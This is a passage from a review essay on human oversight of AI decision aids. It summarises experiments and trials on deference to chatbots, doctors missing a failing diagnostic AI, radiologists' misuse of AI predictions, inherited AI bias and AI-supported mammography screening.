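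The chatbot also made people more confident. Their average confidence was 77% with it and 65% without it, and those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

Time pressure lowered accuracy whether the chatbot was right or wrong. In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on the puzzles it got wrong was 20% without a time limit and 12% with one. On the puzzles it got right, accuracy was 80% and 71%, respectively.

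Shaw and Nave call the main pattern "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong adopted its answer 73% of the time. They rejected it and found the right answer 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time. Because these figures record only people's answers, somebody who read the chatbot's rationale carefully and was convinced counts as having surrendered, just like somebody who copied the answer without reading it.

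### A diagnostic aid that stopped working

The chatbot's errors were scattered at random. A machine in use can also malfunction, and reviewers then have to notice the change. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice such a change.

Researchers asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The article calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents, who practise under supervision, and 11 were experienced doctors. The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, they had written its recommendations by hand. The recordings came in four blocks of ten, and the recommendations were right for nine recordings in the first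 block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Since half of the recordings were abnormal, guessing would have scored 50%. The doctors using the system did worse than it did while it worked well, and better once it began to fail. But from the second block on, they did worse than participants who judged the same recordings unaided.

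After the experiment, six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, although its last ten recommendations were all wrong.

A simple calculation helps explain what looks like gross inattention. Suppose that a doctor is right about 80% of heart sounds, that the machine really is 96% accurate and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 22% of recordings, and the machine will be right in six out of seven of those. A doctor who believes what the researchers told her should side with the machine nearly every time they disagree.

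This doctor can detect the failure only from how often she disagrees with the machine. If the machine is 96% accurate, she should expect about two disagreements in ten recordings. If it is always wrong, she will disagree whenever she is right, which is about eight times in ten. Participants received no instruction to count disagreements and no feedback on which of their diagnoses were correct.

Some participants seem to have doubted themselves instead. Half of the participants gave a diagnosis before seeing the machine's. Across blocks, their confidence in these first diagnoses fell, while accuracy stayed about the same. Schlicker and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory.

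The steady accuracy of those first diagnoses also makes it unlikely that tiredness explains the decline. But reliability always fell in the same order, and the mismatched pictures appeared just as it dropped to zero, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the results in the last block. The participants had only a recording and a few facts about the patient, whereas a doctor on a ward can examine the patient and order another test.

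People do notice errors in some tasks. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports an experiment in which participants sorted simple visual samples with an AI's advice. Afterwards, 93% of those who had been warned about possible errors said they had detected some, as did 82% of those who had not been warned. People can recognise an error only if they can work out the right answer, and a faint murmur is much harder to judge than a picture.

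Even that may not be enough to stop them following the advice. An earlier set of experiments, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used samples made up of dark and light cells. People made almost no mistakes on most of them, with or without AI help. When a biased AI advised them, they made errors on the one type of sample where its advice was wrong.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

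Cognitive forcing is a popular remedy for this kind of deference. Schlicker and colleagues tested it with the group that gave a diagnosis first. These participants listened to the recording, classified it and rated their confidence, then saw the machine's recommendation and could change their answer. The other group saw the recommendation before hearing the recording.

Over the whole experiment the two groups did about equally well. In the last block, when the machine was always wrong, the group that decided first scored 52% and the other group 65%, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Each group had 24 people and scores varied widely, so a simple 95% interval for this gap runs from about 2 points in favour of deciding first to 27 points against it. The apparent harm may be due to chance, but deciding first is unlikely to have helped much in that block.

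Earlier results were more encouraging. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked people online to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of an AI's suggestions. Some people had to make their own choice first, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some had to ask to see it. These people followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Participants tended to dislike the procedures that worked best.

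The results may differ because noticing a disagreement with the machine doesn't always help people resolve it. Writing down "normal" before the machine displays "abnormal" makes the conflict obvious, but doesn't show who is right. A person choosing between two foods can think again and may well know the answer. A student who is unsure of a heart sound, and who believes that the machine is 96% accurate, has good reason to accept its answer. This is conjecture, because the two experiments differ in many other ways, including their participants and the machine's error rate.

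Deciding first may have benefits that neither experiment measured. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it could help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though it would take more time per patient.

### What it costs to disagree

Reviewers may also let errors stand because correcting them is more work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers, who checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers chose the figures and planted the errors, but labelled each figure on screen as coming from an AI. Half of the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to type in the right one.

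The workers who had to supply a figure made fewer corrections, so they let more wrong figures through but also "corrected" fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the workers who only had to mark errors, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics. Making it more work to object can therefore change which kinds of mistakes get through without changing overall accuracy.

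The kind of error mattered far more than the procedure. Workers caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column. They caught 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. In one case the AI's figure was correct for a technical reason, and only 21% of workers accepted it. Workers spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones, so the time a reviewer spends on a case may be a poor indicator of whether she has found the mistake.

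Whether the first three figures were all wrong or all right had no clear effect on how careful people were later. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers didn't clearly help either, perhaps because it was only 75 pence and few people expected to win it.

Beck and colleagues also found that people with a low opinion of AI were more accurate, because they let fewer errors through. This finding depends on the error rate, which was high, with four of the seven figures that counted towards the score being wrong. A worker who rejected everything would have scored 57%, and one who accepted everything 43%. If only one figure in twenty were wrong, those scores would be 5% and 95%. Sceptics would probably still catch more of a reliable machine's errors, but they would also reject more of its correct outputs, and with few errors to catch, their overall accuracy could be worse. In addition,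 fewer than half of the workers answered the questions about their attitudes.

None of these workers was an expert, and all of them believed that the figures came from an AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether that belief makes a difference. They showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a pupil's five answers to an exercise, each already marked as correct or incorrect. The exercise also carried a grade of 5 out of 10, randomly attributed to a colleague or to an AI. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw only one, which deserved a 2. The teachers then gave their own grade.

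When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points away from the fair grade on average, and those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.6 points away. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22% of the average gap under the colleague label. When the grade was too generous, the label made no clear difference.

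Because only the label varied, the experiment isolates deference to a machine better than the others do. It also suggests that such deference is a small part of the problem. The grade shown was three points off, and the teachers could have worked out the fair one by counting ticks. Yet even when the grade was attributed to a colleague, they left almost half of the error in place when it was harsh and nearly two thirds when it was generous. Perhaps they stuck too closely to the number they were shown, or perhaps they give marks for things other than right answers. The experiment had no group that graded without seeing a number, which could have helped to separate these explanations.

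There is good evidence for the label's effect, but not for Goulas and colleagues' claim that most of it comes from teachers seeing the harsh AI as competent. They report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague whether the grade was harsh or generous. The teachers also gave these ratings after they had graded, when they may have been justifying what they had just done.

### Whether people learn when to trust the machine

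The teachers graded only one exercise, and the heart-sound participants never found out which diagnoses were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that such designs make people look worse than they are. People who learn the correct answer after each case can find out how good they and the machine are, and which kinds of case each handles better.

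Researchers went back to the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and recorded how much opportunity each gave people to learn. Only ten had told participants the right answers during the main task. In the comparisons from those ten, people and machines together did better on average than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), while in the rest they did worse (g = −0.17). The estimated difference was 0.34, with an interval that just includes zero.

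The contrast was greater when the machine also explained its output. The average was then 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may help people tell good advice from bad only after they have seen some of the advice turn out wrong.

Berger and colleagues call the evidence tentative and correlational. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so those with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The 24 comparisons with both feedback and explanations came from only four papers. In three experiments for which the researchers had case-by-case data, people learned to follow a better-performing machine only when the task gave them useful signals.

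Shaw and Nave's third experiment randomly assigned feedback and payment together. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants.

| | Puzzles solved without chatbot | With chatbot, when right | With chatbot, when wrong |
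|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Pay and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

Pay and feedback also made people much better at solving the puzzles on their own. When the chatbot was wrong, they scored 19 points lower than they did without it, compared with 12 points lower for people without pay or feedback. The scores without the chatbot come from a single puzzle per person, so the difference between 12 and 19 could be chance, but there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the harm. People who received them rejected more bad advice, perhaps mainly because they were thinking harder about every puzzle.

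The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback produced the result. Beck and colleagues' bonus had no effect by itself, so feedback is the more likely cause, but their task and payment were different.

Laboratory experiments can also easily give participants feedback on every case, which is hard to do elsewhere. Without it, a reviewer at the rent office might learn less about the software in years of work than a participant learns from thirty puzzles with answers.

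### Thirty cases in one sitting

Berger and colleagues' count shows that the average reflects a narrow range of experience. The typical experiment had 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. Of the 370 comparisons, 332 came from single-session experiments. All 370 came from artificial settings, in a laboratory or online, where people had no other task to do at the same time.

The error rates were unusual too. The chatbot was wrong half the time, the emissions figures more than half the time and the heart-sound system eventually every time. Researchers have a practical reason to use high error rates. If a machine errs once in a hundred cases, only about a quarter of 30-case sessions will contain an error, and researchers would need about 10,000 reviewed cases to observe 100 errors.

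Frequent errors might put people on their guard, so that the experiment overstates how many errors a reviewer would catch after months with a machine that is almost always right. This would fit Bainbridge's account of monitoring, in which attention fades when little happens. The experiment could also understate what an experienced reviewer can do, because participants who are new to the machine and never learn the right answers have had no chance to discover its weaknesses.

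The teachers, the online workers and the heart-sound participants could also use only the material on the screen, so the experiments provide little evidence about reviewers who have information the machine lacks.

Short experiments are better suited to comparing procedures. Teachers were randomly assigned to see the AI label or not, and workers to type in a figure or not, so the differences between the groups are good evidence that the label and the typing had an effect, at least in those tasks. The heart-sound experiment shows that medical training is not enough to make people notice a failing machine. But none of these experiments can supply the catch rate that the formal models need, because the rates they measured, such as 42% for the paid puzzle-solvers and 82% for the workers looking for mistyped digits, come from different work than an organisation's own reviewers do.

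Longer experiments could measure how reviewers change as they keep using a machine. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, split a machine's effect on decisions at a given time into two parts. The *immediate* effect is the change when people use the machine for the first time. The *habituation* effect is the difference between people who have used it all along and people using it for the first time. The sum of the two is the *global* effect, the difference between always having the machine and never having it. A separate *skilling* effect compares people who have just lost the machine with people who never had it.

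Suppose reviewers without software decide 80% of claims correctly. With new software they get 86% right, but after a year of using it they check less and get 78%. If the software then goes down for a day, they get 74%. The immediate effect is +6 points, the habituation effect −8, the global effect −2 and the skilling effect −6. A one-session experiment would measure something close to the +6, and researchers would conclude from it that the software helps.

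Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all four effects by randomly assigning some people to use the machine throughout, some never to use it, and the rest to start or stop at different times. They warn against the common shortcut of switching the machine on and off from case to case for the same person, because what the person learns or forgets on aided cases carries over to unaided ones. Of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over repeated use.

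## Experiments on what is lost or distorted between person and machine

A combined score doesn't show where a wrong answer came from. The person may have left out a fact the machine needed, or the machine may have given a good answer that the person didn't use. To tell these apart, researchers have to record what passes between them at each handoff.

### Describing symptoms to a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied members of the public who asked a language model for medical advice. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing a person with symptoms at home, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that the symptoms might indicate. The 1,298 UK participants each worked through one or two scenarios, choosing a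 course of action and naming the conditions they had considered.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult one of three models or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or trusted website. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full text of the scenarios directly to the models.

Given the full text, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the group without a model, which implies a success rate a little under half. The models alone chose the right course of action 56% of the time, while people in all four groups did so about 43% of the time.

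The conversations show how much went missing on the way in and how much on the way out.

| Model | Named a relevant condition from the full text | Relevant condition came up in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

When the models had to rely on what users typed, they mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations. Users then left it out of their final answers about half the time, even though it was already on their screens, so the second loss was larger than the first.

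The researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what users had omitted. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. One user whose scenario described gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others, whose scenario described a bleed on the brain, reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light in almost the same words. Only one of them mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o advised that user to seek emergency care. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

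In the rent claim, the form had no box for the brother on the sofa, whereas these users could type anything. They still left out decisive facts, because a person without medical training may not know which facts are decisive. Doctors deal with this by asking questions. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be causing the symptoms, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

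The models also made errors. In two of the 30 conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused on an incidental term in the user's message, in one case "Saudi Arabia". Both users' omissions and models' misreadings therefore contributed to the fall from 95% to 69%, but 30 transcripts are too few to estimate the share due to each.

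Users had trouble choosing among the conditions the models suggested. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Users listed 1.33 on average, of which 39% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Part of the loss at this step may reflect the shorter lists, because an answer counted as correct if any condition on it was relevant.

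Tests without human participants would have missed most of this. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but their results on each scenario were unrelated to real people's results. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions also predicted users' results poorly, with some scores above 80% where users scored below 20%.

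However, the participants were acting. A real patient can press on her stomach and answer questions that the scenarios don't cover, but she may also be frightened and in pain. The experiment can't show which difference matters more.

### A second reading of the same X-ray

Radiologists have much more medical knowledge than the chatbot's users with which to judge a machine's suggestions. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured how 227 radiologists used an AI system's predictions. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and gave the probability that each of several abnormalities was present. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw the probabilities calculated by the AI, which had only the image. Some radiologists read every case under all four conditions,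 with at least two weeks between readings, so the researchers could compare the same person's judgment of the same X-ray with and without the AI.

Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the radiologists and the AI against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions moved towards them, which reduced the average gap between radiologist and AI by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

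There was no average effect because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions improved radiologists' performance when the predicted probability of an abnormality was near zero, and worsened it when the probability was in the middle of the range. They helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that there was no abnormality.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how a radiologist combines the two sources:

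log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(her own odds).

The strength of the AI's evidence is its likelihood ratio. An ideal reader would give her own reading and the AI's evidence a weight of 1 each, and would count only what the AI's prediction adds to her own reading. In the best-fitting version, the radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence 0.26. At a weight of 0.26, evidence that should multiply the odds by 8 multiplies them by only about 1.7.

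Underweighting wastes good advice, but it can't explain why the advice did harm, because a radiologist who adjusts her estimate too little in the right direction still ends up more accurate than if she hadn't adjusted it. The harm comes from the radiologists also treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. This is the double counting in the formal models, and it can even move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction.

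Suppose that an abnormality affects 10% of patients, that a radiologist who has studied the X-ray puts the probability at 50%, and that the AI puts it at 30%. The AI's prediction already takes into account the shadow that worried her, so its lower figure is a reason for her to lower her estimate. But 30% is above the 10% base rate, and if she treats it as fresh evidence for the abnormality and gives it a weight of 0.26, she raises her estimate to about 59%. The radiologists made this error on average when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, raising their probabilities when an ideal reader would have lowered them.

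These radiologists benefited when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong, so they must sometimes have revised their estimates downwards. Fear of liability might also make radiologists reluctant to rule anything out, but it did not always stop these radiologists from revising downwards.

Only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI inaccurate, so open distrust doesn't explain the underweighting. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people revise their beliefs after seeing an AI's recommendation, also found that they gave the AI too little weight relative to their own first assessments. These results are compatible with the deference in the heart-sound and chatbot experiments, because people can rely on a machine too little on average and still follow it in cases where they shouldn't. Average reliance is therefore a poor measure of how well people rely on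 a machine.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, given how radiologists actually use the AI's predictions, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output. If radiologists correctly combined the predictions with their own information, many more cases should go to a radiologist with the AI. The estimate depends on the standard they used, which rewards agreement with specialists, and on an AI that didn't see the clinical history.

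### Confidence that readers infer from wording

The radiologists saw the machine's probabilities, but people who use a language model usually see only its prose. The model calculates a probability for each word it produces, and researchers can use these probabilities to work out how strongly it favours its answer over the alternatives. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this internal confidence with the confidence that readers inferred.

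Researchers recruited 301 people in the United States and showed each of them 40 questions with a model's answers, most with an explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right, and the researchers measured how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. If one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the models' internal confidence is higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. The estimates of participants who read the models' ordinary explanations were higher for the right one 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence was a fairly good guide to which answers to doubt, but the explanations conveyed hardly any of that information to readers.

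Readers also took length as a sign of quality. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. Two of the chatbot users in Bean and colleagues' experiment similarly seem to have judged the chatbot by its manner, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The wording of an answer can alert readers to uncertainty if someone adds the warning. When Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", readers adjusted their estimates of whether the answers were correct accordingly. The researchers then looked only at the answers whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. For those answers, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

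Yet the readers' own answers became no more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if a person has a better answer or a way to find one. A caseworker who can phone claimants could use the same warning to decide whom to call.

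The researchers chose questions to cover low and high confidence evenly, and the models answered only about half of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Readers who expected a model's usual performance would therefore look overconfident. This selection matters less for the finding that readers could barely tell good answers from bad ones.

### Explanations, percentages and warnings

Adding explanations to a machine's answers made no clear difference on average in Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled experiments. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites an analysis by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance mainly when engaging with them is easier than doing the task unaided and when people have a reason to scrutinise the output.

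The condition makes sense if a reviewer wants to spend as little effort as she safely can. Suppose the fraud software explained a flag by pointing to two contradictory dates on a payslip. She could check in seconds whether the flag was right. If the software instead reported that "household composition" had added 31 points to the score, she would have to investigate the household herself to find out whether the points were justified. That explanation doesn't help her check the score, but it may still make the score look better supported.

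*Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024) summarises an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients, either alone or with a machine's recommendation and a brief reason for it. Overall, the recommendations made almost no difference to accuracy, and both groups did worse than the machine alone. When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians who saw it did worse than those who had none, so the brief reason did not protect them from the machine's error. Clinicians who knew such systems well followed both right and wrong advice less often, so their familiarity did not help them tell the two apart.

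A system can instead show a percentage, which keeps information that a red banner discards, but people still have to use it well. Barot also describes a 2019 experiment by Green and colleagues in which participants saw a machine's risk score as a percentage and estimated the risk that a defendant would reoffend. They made worse decisions than the machine, could not judge their own accuracy or the machine's, and amplified its bias against certain defendants.

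A designer can also display how often the machine is wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports an experiment in which 175 students classified tissue samples with the help of a biased AI. Some read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The two statements are equivalent, but students who read about the errors followed fewer wrong recommendations. An earlier study by Kim and Song, which the article reviews, found that either statement reduced acceptance of an AI's advice, with no difference between the two. The effect of the wording may therefore depend on the task.

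A general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also helped. But in a further experiment with 243 people, those who had both the warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than those who worked without the AI. The task was one that people did well unaided.

### Keeping a bias after the machine has gone

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, the psychologists Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute used the tissue task to test whether a machine still influences people after they stop using it. Participants decided whether each sample contained more dark or more light cells. The AI's advice was always wrong on samples with a 40/60 mix of colours and right on the others. The experiment had two phases, and participants received the advice only in the first, only in the second, or in neither. The table gives their error rates on the 40/60 samples.

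| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake after they stopped using it. They also made the same mistake on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which they had never seen before. In the third experiment, they put these samples in the category favoured by the AI's bias 3.7 times out of five, compared with 2.7 times for people who had not yet used the AI.

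The last row of the table gives reason to doubt that experience will protect reviewers. The participants in that row had just done 40 samples by themselves with few errors, but once they saw the AI's advice, they did as badly as people who had started with it. Across the third experiment, 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, so many must have known it was fallible.

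In the formal models, the most important number was the share of the machine's misses that a person catches, and these experiments measure something close to it. Unaided people classified about 94% of the AI's problem samples correctly. With the AI's advice, the figure fell to about 64%. After the advice stopped, it was 82% in one experiment and 67% in the other. If an office tested such reviewers on their own after months of using the software, the results would partly reflect the software's judgment.

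The researchers suggest that people may have learned the AI's rule, or may have needed time to start paying attention again. The errors on the new, evenly mixed samples favour learning, because inattention alone would not push people towards the AI's side. It is unclear why the bias faded by half in one experiment and hardly at all in the other. Wrong advice made up a quarter of the AI's recommendations in the third experiment and a sixth in the second, so people may have learned the rule more strongly in the third, but the researchers did not test this.

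They write that such biases can influence people in the long term, but this goes beyond their evidence, since the second phase had only 25 or 40 further samples. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* cites a case study that gives slight evidence of a lasting effect in real work. In it, a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions.

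### How a small bias grows

Vicente and Matute wrote the bias into their AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) instead studied a bias that arose from people's judgments, and traced it into a machine and back to people.

Researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

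The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy as well as slightly biased. If the training answers are random, except that 53% of them are "sad", the faces contain no clue to the answer. The most accurate strategy is then to answer "sad" every time, which is right 53% of the time but turns a bias of three points into a bias of 50. When Glickman and Sharot trained the program on answers like these, it did this. When they trained it on correct answers with the same three-point bias added, the bias stayed at three points. The participants' real answers, which were right 63% of the time, fell between these two cases.

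A new group of people then judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the biased program's answer and could change their own. They switched in about a third of the cases in which the program disagreed. The answers they gave before seeing the program's answer also changed. They had classified 50% of sets as more sad before they started working with the program, and 61% by the last block of trials.

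When the researchers ran the same chain with people in place of the program, the bias did not grow. People who had studied the first group's answers classified 55% of new sets as more sad, which was not significantly different from the first group's rate. In other versions, the researchers misled participants about the source of the answers, and bias grew less when participants believed that the program's answers came from a person. Both the program's exaggerated bias and participants' belief that it was an AI therefore contributed to the growth in bias.

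Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, in which small errors grow into much larger ones. Their experiment followed the bias from people to a program and on to other people. Nobody trained a second program on this second group's answers, so further growth is a prediction. The rent office takes that untested step when it trains the next fraud score on its reviewers' decisions. Its files are probably noisy, since caseworkers disagree about hard claims, and the program in the experiment amplified the bias most when its data were noisy. By contrast, people in these studies who worked with an accurate machine became more accurate.

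### What newer models might change

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the models they used are now old. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. Their separate measurements allow a rough estimate of the benefit, which a single score for user and model together would not. Suppose a newer model's better questions brought up a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, but users still left it out of their answers half the time. Users would then name a relevant condition in about 48% of cases, roughly the rate of the people who used a search engine or other familiar sources. For users to do much better, the model would also have to present its suggestions in a way that helped them tell which to take seriously.

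Newer models may also state their confidence more reliably, but recent test results are mixed. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, although models that reason step by step give more nuanced estimates. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models assign a higher probability to an answer when it appears as their own than when it appears in the user's message. Developers may therefore get a better confidence figure to show reviewers by submitting the answer as if the user had written it.

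A better machine is less likely to eliminate the radiologists' mistakes, because they lie in how people combine two readings of one image. If the AI were more accurate, radiologists would lose more accuracy by underweighting its predictions. If it could also read the clinical history, its evidence would overlap more with the radiologist's.

In the tissue experiments, the researchers placed a biased label above a picture instead of using a real model. Participants followed the bias and then kept it. Better models may expose people to fewer such biases, but people who encounter one are no better protected than the participants were, and they have less reason to look for it when the machine is otherwise reliable.

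## Trials and records of systems in use

Most participants in the laboratory experiments judged prepared cases in a single session, and nobody's health or freedom depended on their answers. Evidence from clinics, courts and public offices is more realistic because staff there use a machine for months on cases with real consequences. But the right answer to a real case often stays unknown.

### Sorting mammograms between one reader and two

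European breast-screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. In southwest Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or reading supported by software. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in the trial's interim report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. The software marked suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or more, but radiologists read the scan without the marks before switching them on. They were told to call back every woman in the riskiest 1% for further tests, unless the software had raised an obvious false alarm. A radiologist made every final decision.

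*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the number of cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings.

| | With software | Two readers, no software |
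|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using the software found more cancers, with hardly any more false alarms and 44% fewer readings. The interim analysis of the first 80,000 women had already shown the same reduction in readings. Lång and colleagues estimated that the avoided readings would have taken one radiologist 4.6 months at 50 scans an hour.

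The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. There were 12% fewer with the software, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference may be due to chance. The trial's aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did.

The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with the software and 93 without it. Radiologists using the software found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. The other 65 or so could reflect chance, cancers that the standard group's next screening would catch, or cancers that would never have harmed anyone. Hernström and colleagues were somewhat reassured that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones and that none of the extra in situ cancers was of the lowest grade. But none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation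 or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning.

### Why the Swedish system may have worked

The software sorted the scans extremely well. The interim report gives the numbers for each level of risk.

| Score | Women | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | one | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | one | 30 | about 210 |
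| 10 | 2,875 | two | 208 | 14 |

The second reader read the 7% of scans that contained 85% of the cancers found. Radiologists also knew before looking at a scan whether the chance of cancer was remote or serious. Lång and colleagues intended this, expecting radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on scans with low scores and miss fewer cancers on scans with high ones. An ideal operator in the contingent criterion model adjusts her cutoff in the same way. Lång and colleagues describe the design as taking advantage of the bias that AI introduces, which most designers try to suppress.

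Radiologists also read the scans that the software scored as low risk (1 to 7) and found six cancers among them. If a rent office sends its reviewers only flagged claims, they cannot find the claims that should have been flagged but weren't.

The radiologists called back only 39% of the women in the extra-high-risk group, despite their instructions, so they were not simply accepting the flags. In the interim data, 72% of the women they called back from this group had cancer. Further tests then showed the clinic which of its suspicions were right, a kind of feedback that most laboratory participants lacked. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned from it, because the gain in detection was 20% at the interim analysis and 29% by the end. This is a guess, and the later figure could also be partly luck.

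The trial tested all these features together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The combination found more cancers than two radiologists did, but we don't know whether it achieved synergy, because the trial had no group in which the software decided alone.

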